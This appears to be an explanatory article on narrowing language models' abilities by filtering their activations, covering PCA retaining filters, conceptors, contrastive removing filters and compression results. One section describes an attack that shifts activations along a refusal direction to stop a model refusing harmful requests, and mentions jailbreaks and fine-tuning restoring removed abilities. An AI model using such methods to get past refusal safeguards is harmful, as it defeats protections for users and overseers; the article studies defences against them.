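# Restricting a language model's capabilities by filtering its activations

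## What filtering a model's activations means, and why it was proposed

Activation filtering is a way to restrict what a language model can do by changing its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. The weights, which are the values the model learned in training, stay the same. A filter sits between two steps of the computation and passes on only part of the vector that the earlier step produced. The aim is to narrow a general model to one job. For example, a company might put a model on its website to answer questions about its software, but the same model can also explain organic chemistry, discuss Roman history and write sonnets. Work that belongs to the job is *in-scope*, and everything else the model can do is *out-of-scope*. The filter is meant to remove the out-of-scope abilities and leave the in-scope ones working.

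### Activations and the residual stream

A language model receives text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, each vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, using attention to bring in information from earlier tokens and a small network called a multilayer perceptron to process each token separately. The vector that the layers update is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for every token that could come next.

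An *activation* is the vector $h_{\ell,t}$ that the model computes at layer $\ell$ for the token at position $t$. It holds $d$ numbers, where $d$ is often several thousand. A 1,000-token prompt in a 32-layer model produces 32,000 of these vectors in the residual stream. Later layers depend on earlier ones only through these vectors, so a filter placed after layer 10 alters the input to every layer from 11 onwards.

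### Concepts as directions

Setting one number in an activation to zero does not delete one concept, because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated kinds of input, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Filters instead work with *directions*, which are fixed patterns across all the numbers in an activation. Any activation contains some amount of a given direction, possibly none.

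The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that concepts correspond to directions in a model's activation space. The standard illustration uses word vectors. The vector from "man" to "woman" is close to the vector from "king" to "queen", so adding this male-to-female direction to "king" gives a vector near "queen". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes an activation as the sum $h = \sum_i c_i$, where $c_i$ is the vector for concept $C_i$ in the text. Sharkey and colleagues add that a concept's strength corresponds to the length of its vector. If all this were exactly true, filtering would only require finding the vectors of the unwanted concepts and subtracting them.

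The linear representation hypothesis isn't exactly true. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, on which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, on which some features are. Counterexamples have disproved the strong version. Several language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, and a circle needs two dimensions. The weak version is well supported. One direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet represents the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers strengthened it, the model steered its answers towards the bridge. But somebody building a filter needs to know whether the next concept, layer or model will also fit this pattern, and the weak version doesn't guarantee that it will.

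Two cases in the survey show how this can go wrong. In the first, researchers studied a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, using *probes*, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from activations. Probes for white stones against black were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for "my" stones against "your" stones reached 99%. The information was linear, but it was organized by player rather than by color. In the second case, researchers found linear representations in the models GPT-J and OLMo 7B for relations whose members often appear together in text, such as country and capital. They found none for rarer pairings, such as company and chief executive, so a filter for obscure knowledge may have no direction to target.

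The word "direction" can also mislead, because it covers different mathematical objects, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. One is a displacement $v$, the change in the activation when a concept changes. Another is a readout $w$, the weights with which a probe computes $w^\top h$. Both are lists of $d$ numbers, but they need not point the same way, and a change of coordinates $h \mapsto Ah$ turns $v$ into $Av$ but $w$ into $A^{-\top}w$. So a probe that detects chemistry with high accuracy has not necessarily found the direction whose removal would stop the model doing chemistry. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) similarly distinguishes features that a model represents linearly from features that later computation can also access linearly.

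Directions can still be useful. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformers, but still finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some human-interpretable features well. How well filtering works depends on how far that approximation holds.

### Projection

Some concepts, such as the days of the week, need more than one direction to represent them, so a filter for them needs a *subspace*. A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be built by scaling and adding a chosen set of directions. One direction gives a line, and two give a plane. *Projection* replaces a vector with the part of it that lies in a given subspace.

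An activation with only two numbers, $h = (3, 1)$, can be split using the direction $b = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. The amount of $b$ in $h$ is the dot product, $3 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.6$. The part of $h$ along $b$ is $2.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08)$, and the remainder is $(3, 1) - (1.56, 2.08) = (1.44, -1.08)$. A *retaining filter* keeps the directions that in-scope work uses and drops the rest, so if $b$ is the only such direction, the filter passes on $(1.56, 2.08)$. A *removing filter* deletes directions tied to out-of-scope work and keeps the rest. If $b$ is the only direction deleted, it passes on $(1.44, -1.08)$.

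Let $B$ be the matrix whose columns are the $k$ directions, each of length 1 and all perpendicular to one another. The retaining filter outputs $BB^\top h$, and the removing filter outputs $h - BB^\top h$. When $k$ is much smaller than $d$, the retaining filter discards far more of the activation. In a model with $d = 4{,}096$, a retaining filter with 100 directions discards 3,996 dimensions, while a removing filter with the same directions discards 100.

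Projection destroys information. Adding one unit of $b$ to the earlier $h$ gives $(3.6, 1.8)$, but the removing filter still outputs $(1.44, -1.08)$, so later layers can't distinguish the two original activations from the filtered vector alone. Activation steering, the better-known technique of adding a fixed vector to an activation, doesn't destroy information, because subtracting the vector restores the original.

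A common way to find the directions is *principal component analysis* (PCA). The model processes a collection of texts, its activations are recorded, and their average is subtracted from each. PCA then finds the direction along which the resulting vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to it, and so on. The first $k$ directions span the $k$-dimensional subspace that preserves the most variation in the sample. PCA requires no labels and no theory of what any direction means. This suits a retaining filter, which only needs its directions to cover in-scope work together.

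However, PCA ranks directions by how much activations vary along them, and a direction with little variation may still determine the model's answer. The ranking also depends on the choice of scale. Yao and colleagues note that PCA needs a notion of length and angle to order directions by variance, so stretching one coordinate tenfold can change the order. PCA also can't return more directions than the activation has dimensions, but models appear to represent more concepts than that. Sharkey and colleagues give this as one reason PCA has fallen out of favour as a way to break language models into parts.

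### The argument for models that lack what they do not need

The usual way to restrict a deployed model to its task is to instruct or train it to decline everything else. In *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023), Stephen Casper, posting as scasper, argued that this leaves the other abilities in place. Jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) had repeatedly brought them back. So had fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), in one case with as few as ten examples. Casper took the research on fine-tuning as evidence that it mostly adds a thin wrapper around mechanisms from the original training. He proposed instead that a model for high-stakes use should have only the knowledge its application requires. Much of the appeal was protection against failures that nobody can foresee or provoke before deployment, since testing for misuse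 of an ability matters less if the model lacks that ability.

Casper called narrowing a model's capabilities *scoping* and divided it into two kinds. Passive scoping makes a model generally incapable of anything but the desired task (a whitelist), while active scoping makes it incapable of particular undesirable things (a blacklist). The passive methods in the post were curating the training data, training in ways that encourage forgetting, and compressing a model so that it keeps only its performance on the target task. Casper thought data curation seemed powerful, but worried that a model might learn harmful things from data that looks benign, and that a model trained only on strictly curated data might not be capable enough to be useful. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* later tested data curation on knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The active methods included editing activations,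 erasing concepts and ablating subspaces.

That left a gap, a whitelist applied to the activations of an existing model. Adriano Hernandez set out to fill it in his 2025 MIT thesis, *On Passive-Scoping as a method for Large Language Model Robustness to Jailbreaks*. He observes that current safeguards mostly restrict known attacks and known unwanted capabilities. Developers cannot anticipate all of either, so the list of restrictions is always incomplete. Information security has long faced the same problem and addresses it with the *principle of least privilege*, which grants each user or program only the access its task requires. Under the same principle, AI developers would specify the knowledge and capabilities a system should keep and restrict all others by default. Hernandez built such filters from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from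 a large learned dictionary.

Delcourt, Baek and colleagues, including Hernandez, make the comparison with security more concrete in a 2025 post by citing well-run networks, which block every port that nobody has expressly opened. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes least privilege, but applies it to AI agents from the outside, through permissions, isolated environments and limits on file and network access. Hernandez's version is meant to restrict what the model can work out, which those outside controls leave unchanged.

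Blocking by default works on a network because ports are separate, so closing one doesn't affect another. A retaining filter blocks *directions* by default rather than abilities. An unlisted ability will disappear if it depends on directions outside the retained subspace, but will survive if it uses the same directions as the in-scope work. The whitelist's appeal is its protection against unknown abilities, and that protection is limited by how separate their directions are from those the in-scope work uses. Omitting an item from a whitelist also stops part of the job from working, whereas omitting one from a blacklist leaves an unwanted ability in place.

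In-scope work also depends on general abilities. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* observes that single-purpose deployments such as coding assistants still "require general language understanding". A coding assistant has to follow instructions, handle negation and understand a badly written bug report in English, and it would use the same skills to answer a question about poisons. Casper's standard requires precise removal, since a model stripped of knowledge useful for bioterrorism should still pass a secondary-school biology exam. A filter's *collateral loss* is the in-scope performance it destroys.

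Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, show on a small scale that narrow skills can depend on broader ones. They trained toy networks to determine whether a set of 16 bits contains an odd number of ones. When the training data also included the four simpler tasks that make up the large one, each on 4 bits, 27 of 40 networks learned the large task within two billion samples. When the data contained only the large task, none of the 40 did. They call the task fairly contrived, and the experiment concerns learning a skill, not keeping it. Even so, the result makes it plausible that a finished model's specialised abilities depend on parts it also uses for many other things.

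### Refusing, answering badly and no longer computing the answer

Suppose a user asks a filtered coding assistant about virology and gets no useful reply. The model may have classified the question as off-topic and refused to answer. It may have given a garbled or wrong answer even though its activations still contained the relevant knowledge. Or it may no longer compute the answer at all, so that nothing in the filtered model contains it. Claims about scoping can easily confuse these outcomes, which are not equally valuable.

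Many deployers want a model to refuse requests outside its intended domain, and *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* defines scoping as rejecting such requests. Refusal is also the outcome that leaves the model's underlying ability most intact. A detector can trigger a refusal without changing any ability, and *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) uses the model's internal features to detect text outside the domain. Filtering activations does not by itself make a model refuse, so a deployer who wants refusals has to add another mechanism. Delcourt and colleagues make this point about a related idea, fixing which parts of a model may run. Without that added mechanism, a user who asks a medical question may get a fluent but wrong answer from a model that can no longer give a right one.

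Ordinary tests can separate refusals from bad answers. Delcourt and colleagues, for example, used multiple-choice questions with four answers and added a fifth option that counted as refusing. But a low score doesn't show whether the model has lost the knowledge, and with a weak model it shows very little. Before any restriction, their two small Llama models scored 33% and 48% on science questions, where random guessing among the four answers gives 25%.

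Showing that a model no longer computes an answer requires trying to get the answer back. Michaud and colleagues tried this with their toy networks after deleting neurons to remove one task and keep another. They could often recover part of the removed skill with further training too brief to teach such a task from scratch. In some networks the skill stayed lost, depending on the random starting point. Casper's post asked for similar attempts on real models, using jailbreaks, fine-tuning on a little related data, relevant papers in the prompt, and probes that look for the forbidden knowledge in the activations. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish shrinking the set of computations a model can perform from denying access through learned behaviour. Passing every such test would show only that the filtered model cannot compute the answer. The underlying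 weights are unchanged, and anyone who controls the software that runs them can remove the filter.

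## Keeping only the directions that in-scope text uses

To build the simplest retaining filter, a developer runs PCA on the activations that in-scope examples produce. The model's later layers then receive only the part of each activation that lies along the leading directions.

### Building the filter

Suppose a company wants a model that answers questions about its software. The developer picks a layer and runs a collection of past questions and answers through the model. If the collection holds 500,000 tokens, the layer produces 500,000 activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$. Their mean is $m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i$, and their covariance matrix is

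$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - m)(h_i - m)^\top.$$

The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are the principal components, and the eigenvalue of each equals the variance of the activations along it. The developer sorts them by eigenvalue and places the first $k$, each scaled to length 1, in the columns of a matrix $V$. In deployment, the filter replaces every activation $h$ at that layer with

$$h' = m + VV^\top(h - m).$$

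The formula subtracts the in-scope average from an activation, keeps the part of the result that lies in the retained subspace, and adds the average back. If a user asks about Roman history, the later layers receive the average software-support activation plus any variation the history question shares with software support.

The first $k$ components preserve as much variation as any $k$ directions can, but only in activations from the in-scope text used to compute them. The calculation doesn't use out-of-scope text, so damage to out-of-scope abilities is a side effect, and the procedure doesn't ensure that it is large.

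The developer also has to choose $k$. A low value raises the collateral loss, and a high value lets more out-of-scope work through. Even an out-of-scope activation with no relation to the retained subspace would keep, on average, a fraction $k/d$ of its squared distance from the mean, or about 24% with $k = 1{,}000$ and $d = 4{,}096$. The developer can keep enough directions to reach a target such as 99% of the variance, but it is safer to test the filtered model on held-out in-scope text.

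The choice of token positions depends on what the directions are for. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) uses PCA to find the skills a model uses. For reasoning tasks, it averages the activations over all tokens of a text. For safety, it focuses on the first generated token, which largely determines whether the model complies or refuses. A filter that runs at every token probably needs directions from every token, since averaging over a whole answer hides the variation between tokens.

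A filter at a single layer blocks the dropped directions only at that point. If the remaining directions still identify the words of the question, later layers may retrieve the missing facts. Filtering at every layer makes this harder, but the losses compound. If each of 32 layers kept 99% of the signal, $0.99^{32}$, or about 72%, would remain. That figure is only illustrative, because real layers don't lose signal at a fixed, independent rate. Projecting onto the same subspace a second time removes nothing more, and each layer adds to the residual stream.

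### Variance is not use

A small example shows how far PCA's ranking by variance can depart from what the model's output depends on. Suppose in-scope activations, measured from their mean, have three independent coordinates with variances 9, 4 and 0.01. The total is 13.01, so keeping the first two components retains $13/13.01$, or 99.9%, of the variance. Now suppose a later layer computes an output by reading the coordinates with weights 1, 0.5 and 20. The variance of that output is

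$$1^2 \times 9 + 0.5^2 \times 4 + 20^2 \times 0.01 = 9 + 1 + 4 = 14.$$

The dropped coordinate accounted for $4/14$, or 29%, of the output's variance. A developer who relied on a 99.9% variance target would have approved this filter.

The same filter also lets out-of-scope material through. If an out-of-scope activation differs from the mean by $(1, 2, 3)$, the filter reduces that difference to $(1, 2, 0)$, which keeps $5/14$, or 36%, of its squared length. The developer can't tell from that percentage how much ability survives, because the output above falls from 62 to 2, while an output that depends only on the first two coordinates doesn't change at all.

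Low-variance directions carry readable information in real models too. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on one dataset and then on another. A linear probe on its activations could identify which dataset the material in a prompt belonged to. Yet the activations for the two datasets overlapped completely along the first two principal components, and the first ten components explained less than 30% of the variance. A PCA filter with a small $k$ could erase this signal. However, the probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

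A developer can rank directions by more than their variance. Sakr and Khailany (2024), in *ESPACE*, a method for compressing models, derive six ways to choose a projection and test all six at each layer. Two use the activations alone, two also take account of the weights that read the activation, and two take account of how sensitive the model's overall error is to it. One version in each pair normalises for the activation's length, so that a few very long activations don't dominate the result. The basic weight-based version replaces the covariance matrix with

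$$\mathbb{E}\left[xx^\top ww^\top + ww^\top xx^\top\right],$$

where $x$ is an activation and $w$ is a set of weights that reads it. In the three-coordinate example, the top direction under this rule is proportional to $(1.03, 0.24, 1.02)$. The third coordinate, which PCA ranked last, now counts almost as much as the first. A filter built this way should need fewer directions for the same in-scope performance, which would leave less room for everything else.

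### Shrinking directions gradually

A hard cut-off keeps direction number $k$ in full and discards the next one entirely, even if their variances are nearly equal. A *conceptor* shrinks each direction by an amount that depends on its variance. Herbert Jaeger introduced conceptors in 2014 as a way to control recurrent neural networks. The conceptor is the matrix

$$C = R(R + \alpha^{-2}I)^{-1},$$

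where $I$ is the identity matrix and $R$ is the covariance matrix of the in-scope activations. (Jaeger's original version did not subtract the mean.) The number $\alpha$, called the aperture, controls how much passes through. For activations measured from their mean, $C$ minimises the average of $\|h - Ch\|^2$ plus a penalty of $\alpha^{-2}\|C\|^2$, so it balances accurate reconstruction against the size of the filter matrix. Along a principal component with variance $\lambda$, it multiplies the activation by

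$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha^{-2}}.$$

Directions with variance far above $\alpha^{-2}$ pass almost unchanged, and those far below it nearly vanish.

With $\alpha = 10$, the three coordinates of the worked example are multiplied by 0.999, 0.998 and 0.5, so the third coordinate, which PCA would have dropped, keeps half its size. But the out-of-scope vector $(1, 2, 3)$ keeps 52% of its squared length, compared with 36% under the hard filter. With $\alpha = 1$, the factors are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.01. The out-of-scope vector then keeps only 24%, but the useful third coordinate is almost removed. The conceptor makes the trade-off smoother, but it still ranks directions by variance, so it shrinks low-variance directions the most even when they are useful.

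Gradual shrinking is also a weaker restriction because it can be reversed. Doubling a coordinate that the conceptor has halved restores it exactly, and later layers could in principle learn to do this with further training. Hard projection sets the coordinates it removes to zero, so their values cannot be restored. But the shrinking compounds when a conceptor is applied repeatedly. A factor of 0.9 applied at 32 layers leaves about 3% of whatever the residual stream carries through all of them, whereas repeating the same hard projection has no further effect.

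Hard filters and conceptors both describe the whole job with one mean and one set of directions. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) instead models activation space as a mixture of local regions, each with its own centre and a few directions. A coding assistant might need one region for reading bug reports and another for writing code. A filter with several regions could fit such a job more tightly than a single subspace large enough to contain both regions.

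### How many directions a model needs

Most of the measurements come from research on model compression. Engineers in that field try to shrink a model while preserving as much of its ability as possible, rather than to remove abilities, but their results still show how many directions a model can lose before its ordinary performance suffers.

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) presents the closest match to a PCA retaining filter, a method for shrinking a model's weight matrices. The method rotates the residual stream to align its coordinates with its principal components, then deletes the coordinates with the smallest eigenvalues. The rotation alone does not change the model's predictions, because the normalisation step between blocks only rescales a vector's length, which rotation preserves, and the next weight matrix can undo the rotation. The deletion acts much like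 a retaining filter at every block, although the method does not subtract the mean before PCA.

Ashkboos and colleagues first planned to use one rotation for the whole model. They found that the activations at different blocks were not aligned, so they gave each block its own rotation and inserted a matrix into the residual connection to convert between them. So a developer can't assume that directions from layer 10 will suit layer 20.

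Ashkboos and colleagues measured the damage by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is on a given text. Lower is better. With PCA directions computed from 1,024 sequences of Wikipedia text, deleting 30% of the dimensions raised the perplexity of Llama 2 7B from 5.47 to 8.12, and that of the larger OPT 66B only from 9.33 to 9.85. When they instead deleted the rows or columns with the smallest norms, without first rotating to the PCA directions, perplexity rose into the thousands after a few deletions.

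Those results are less encouraging for somebody who wants to restrict a model. With 25% of the dimensions deleted and no further training, OPT 66B kept 99% of its performance on five benchmarks of common sense and school science, and Llama 2 70B kept 96%. The retained directions came from Wikipedia articles or from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, not from the benchmarks. So they also supported tasks outside the text used to find them, although the researchers consider Alpaca similar to the benchmark tasks.

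The same cuts harm some newer models more than others. *IrekoGPT* (Moriello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) repeated the SliceGPT procedure on four models, using 128 sequences of Wikipedia text. The table gives each model's perplexity on other text from the same collection.

| Model | Unmodified | 10% deleted | 20% deleted | 30% deleted | 35% deleted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.47 | 5.93 | 6.82 | 8.52 | 10.18 |
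| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.24 | 8.05 | 11.29 | 19.41 | 27.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.75 | 12.69 | 16.36 | 23.31 | 29.20 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.71 | 18.51 | 20.42 | 23.39 | 26.38 |

Deleting 30% of the dimensions triples Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity but raises Qwen3-1.7B's by only 40%. A value of $k$ that works for one model may therefore not work for another, even one of about the same size.

Cuts at one layer affect later ones, so SliceGPT works from the first layer to the last and computes each layer's directions from activations that already reflect the earlier cuts. Moriello and colleagues also tried computing all the directions from the intact model and then cutting every layer at once. For Llama 3.1 8B with 35% of the dimensions deleted, cutting all at once gave a perplexity of 57.19, compared with 27.02 for the sequential procedure. When filtering several layers, it is therefore better to fit the filters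 in order, with the earlier filters running while activations are collected for the next.

Further training lets a model work with far fewer directions. Sakr and Khailany project the inputs to individual weight matrices, so the residual stream stays at full width. For a square matrix, halving the stored weights means keeping a quarter of the input dimensions. They added projections one layer at a time, starting where the damage was smallest. Perplexity barely rose until the model was 20 to 40% smaller, then climbed faster. Without retraining, the perplexity of a 22-billion-parameter GPT-3 model rose from 6.55 to 6.61 at 20% compression. After retraining on 330 billion tokens, its perplexity was 6.73 at 55% compression.

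Llama 2 7B lost more. Its average score on five benchmarks fell from 65.6 to 60.4 at 50% compression, even after retraining on 200 billion tokens. In both cases the retraining used general text, which adjusted the weights to support general abilities with fewer directions. A developer who wants to restrict a model with a retaining filter would have to skip this retraining or use only in-scope text for it.

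These compression methods aim to preserve general performance. Li, Asante and colleagues (2024), in *Basis Selection*, instead fit the compression to one task, with a method called Basel. It changes the weights and so is not strictly an activation filter, but it shows how a developer can let the task decide which directions matter. Basel first splits each weight matrix into a sum:

$$W = \sum_i s_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

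Each term measures how much of direction $v_i$ the incoming activation contains, multiplies that amount by the strength $s_i$, and writes the result along direction $u_i$. Basel keeps the original directions fixed, retrains their strengths on examples of the target task, and drops the terms whose strengths become small. It also learns a few new terms, and finishes by fine-tuning the smaller model.

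Li and colleagues tested Basel on school mathematics and Python programming. After fine-tuning, the uncompressed Llama 2 7B solved 66.4% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Compressed sevenfold with Basel, it solved about 46%. Ranking the terms by their strengths in the fine-tuned model, without relearning those strengths, gave 27% at the same size. On the HumanEval programming benchmark, a model compressed sixfold solved 12% of the problems with Basel and 5% with the simpler ranking. Relearning the strengths for the task therefore works better than using the existing ones, at least under heavy compression.

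They also translated some of the $u_i$ directions into the tokens they most encourage. One direction encouraged "iPhone", "Xcode" and other words related to Apple, and another encouraged American place names. A version of the model fine-tuned on mathematics still had a direction for non-English characters. That single example fits Casper's view that fine-tuning leaves much of the original model in place. Li and colleagues tested their mathematics models only on mathematics and their programming models only on programming, so their results don't show which other abilities the compression removed. *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on Basel and treats the choice of which terms to keep as the central problem.

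### Whether out-of-scope abilities disappear

None of these studies fitted a pure PCA retaining filter to one job and then measured the loss of out-of-scope abilities, so none directly tested the main claim for the method, that it removes unlisted abilities by default. A direct test would lower $k$ step by step and track both in-scope and out-of-scope scores. It would also need two comparison filters of the same size, one with directions from general text and one with random directions. Otherwise, a fall in out-of-scope scores might only mean that the filter had damaged the whole model.

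The nearest measurement comes from research with a different aim, defending against attackers who control a model's activations. Such an attacker can find a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and shift the activations along it to stop the model refusing. In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) tried to prevent this by reducing the number of dimensions. They derive an upper bound on how flexibly a linear classifier can separate examples. The bound grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, so they expect a useful attack direction to be harder to find in a smaller space. An upper bound makes that plausible but doesn't prove it, so the main evidence is their experiments.

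They tried two designs and fine-tuned the model after adding the projection in each. The first applies a random projection inside one attention head per layer, to the vectors that determine which earlier tokens the head draws on. In Llama 2 7B, it reduces these vectors from 128 dimensions to 64. The second, called a bottleneck, adds a trained pair of matrices after the model's first layer to compress the activation and expand it again. The main results give its width in Llama 2 7B as 2,048 of the 4,096 dimensions, but the appendix on training settings lists 64. Neither design uses PCA. They trained both designs on harmful prompts with refusals, and the bottleneck also on ordinary instructions with normal answers.

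Llama 2 7B Chat refused 97% of harmful requests before the attack and 3% after it. With the bottleneck, it still refused 95% under attack, compared with 55% after the same fine-tuning without a bottleneck. With the random projection, it refused 94%, compared with 66% for that projection's own fine-tuning control. The attack also makes models refuse harmless requests, and the Llama 2 model with the bottleneck still refused 30% of those. The defence was weaker on Qwen2 7B, where the bottleneck model refused only 23% of harmful requests under attack. Neither projection helped against an attack that searches for adversarial prompt text and does not explicitly use a direction. That attack succeeded 42% of the time on the original Llama 2 model, 43% with the bottleneck and 53% with the random projection.

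The models' other losses are more relevant to a retaining filter. The next table gives their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that was not in the fine-tuning data. The results in the fine-tuned column use the same training settings as the random projection.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned only | Random projection | Bottleneck |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 24.3% | 22.1% | 1.9% | 21.1% |
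| Gemma 1.1 7B | 50.6% | 39.8% | 14.8% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 82.0% | 81.5% | 27.7% | 27.8% |

Fine-tuning alone did little harm to Llama 2 and Qwen2, so the random projection caused most of the damage. In Llama 2 it also cut the score for summarising dialogues from 23.9 to 7.4, and for writing database queries from 14.3 to 6.9. Teo and colleagues suggest that the projection compressed the model's knowledge too far. A projection can therefore destroy abilities that its training data did not cover. But nobody had chosen those abilities for removal, and the model also got worse at general text, with perplexity rising from 9.2 to 16.1. The bottleneck's effect depended heavily on the model. It lowered Llama 2's mathematics score by about three percentage points and Qwen2's by more than fifty.

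Filtering can be selective only if different kinds of text use different directions. A self-described beginner tested this informally on Llama 3 8B and posted the results to an online forum. The experimenter pooled one text's activations from all layers and tokens, found their leading directions without subtracting the mean, and projected every layer onto the top $n$. The experimenter then searched for the smallest $n$ at which the filtered model predicted the text as well as the unfiltered one. For a short text about the meaning of life, this was 1,886 of the 4,096 dimensions. With that filter and no prompt, the model wrote new text that stayed close to the original subject but had partly broken grammar.

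The experimenter then compared the subspaces of four texts and found that each pair overlapped about as much as random subspaces of the same sizes would. Two random subspaces of 2,000 dimensions, for example, would overlap by about 977 dimensions' worth. This suggests that different texts use different subspaces. A filter could exploit that, but two in-scope texts might differ just as much. In that case, a filter that kept every direction that any in-scope text uses would soon keep everything, because three random subspaces of 2,000 dimensions together span all 4,096 dimensions.

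In a larger run with more than 1,200 generated texts, even the least-used direction kept, on average, about half of its squared length when projected onto a text's subspace. The experimenter concluded that the model has no directions reserved for one domain, though some may matter more in one domain than in another. The evidence for this is thin because most of the texts were mathematics questions, so the run compared few domains. Pooling the layers may also have inflated the number of directions each text seemed to need, because Ashkboos and colleagues found that different blocks are not aligned with one another.

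## Removing the directions that mark out-of-scope text

A developer needs both in-scope and out-of-scope text to build a removing filter, though in-scope text alone is enough for a retaining filter. The developer runs both kinds of text through the model, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and deletes the directions along which they differ.

### Finding a direction by contrast

Suppose the software company wants its assistant to stop giving medical advice. The developer writes pairs of prompts. An out-of-scope prompt might be "What dose of ibuprofen is safe for a child?", and its in-scope partner "What timeout is safe for a slow connection?" At a chosen layer, the difference between the activations for pair $i$ is

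$$\delta_i = h_i^{\text{out}} - h_i^{\text{in}}.$$

The simplest method, *difference-in-means*, averages these differences over all $n$ pairs to get $\bar\delta$ and scales the result to length 1. The filter then deletes that one direction. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) describes difference-in-means as a widely used way to find directions for activation steering. Researchers typically compute a candidate direction for each layer and token position, then choose one, such as the one that most affects the model's answers.

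Pham and colleagues point out that two kinds of text may have the same mean along a direction but vary along it by different amounts, so comparing means can miss a real difference. Suppose the company also wants to block legal advice. Medical and legal questions might both lie 2 units above their in-scope partners along the first coordinate, while medical questions lie 3 units above and legal questions 3 units below along the second. The differences are then $(2, 3)$ for medical questions and $(2, -3)$ for legal ones, and with equal numbers of each, their mean is $(2, 0)$. Deleting the direction of this mean leaves the second coordinate untouched, although that coordinate also separates both subjects from in-scope text.

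*Singular value decomposition* (SVD) can find both coordinates. The developer stacks the differences as the rows of a matrix $D$ and factors it as $D = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, ordered by how much of the differences' total squared length lies along each. The first $k$ columns form the matrix $B$, and the filter is

$$h' = (I - BB^\top)h.$$

SVD picks up both consistent differences and varying ones, because

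$$\frac{1}{n}D^\top D = \bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top + \operatorname{Cov}(\delta).$$

In the example, this matrix has 4 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The leading direction is therefore the second coordinate, which the average missed. But with $k = 1$ the filter would delete only that coordinate and leave the difference that medical and legal questions have in common. SVD also doesn't separate meaningful from accidental variation, so with a large $k$ the filter may delete whatever else happened to vary between the pairs.

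### Why the pairs must match

The subtraction cancels whatever the two prompts in a pair share and leaves everything else. If the medical examples are long case notes and the in-scope examples are one-line questions, the difference also encodes length and format. A filter built from that difference would make the assistant worse at handling long bug reports. Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, call this a structural limitation of difference-in-means, since the resulting vector includes every axis on which the two sets of examples differ.

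Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured the effect by deliberately biasing the topics of their examples. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering models towards chosen concepts, and built two equally sized sets of examples. One set kept the natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the other came from a single cluster of topics. They computed each steering vector as the mean activation for a concept minus the average of the means for all concepts.

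With the skewed examples, the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the planted topic direction, so about 72% of its squared length lay along the topic. Its AxBench score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Deleting the known topic direction from the vector brought the score back to 0.583. Xenos and colleagues added these vectors to activations rather than deleting them, but a removing filter built from the skewed vector would delete mostly the topic and miss much of the intended concept.

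Pairs can also be too similar. A company that sells software to hospitals might pair a request for medical advice with a question about its dosage calculator. Both prompts draw on medical knowledge, so the medical knowledge cancels out and the filter leaves it in place.

### Moving the filter into the weights

A developer can make some filters permanent by changing the weights. If a component of the model computes $Wx$ from an input $x$, then

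$$(I - BB^\top)(Wx) = \big((I - BB^\top)W\big)x.$$

On the left, the software computes the output and then filters it, every time the model runs. On the right, the developer multiplies the two matrices once and stores the result in place of $W$. With the direction $b = (0.6, 0.8)$ from the earlier example,

$$I - bb^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If $Wx = (3, 1)$, both routes give $(1.44, -1.08)$.

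The edited model needs no extra computation and runs in ordinary software. Users can't restore the filtered abilities by switching off a filter, because the edited matrix no longer contains the deleted part of $W$. They would need the original weights or further training.

The equivalence covers only what $W$ contributes to the activation. Many components add a fixed bias vector $c$ after multiplying by $W$. A filter acts on all of $Wx + c$, so the developer must also replace $c$ with $(I - BB^\top)c$. If $c = (1, 0)$ and the developer leaves it unchanged, the output in the example becomes $(2.44, -1.08)$, which again contains 0.6 units of $b$.

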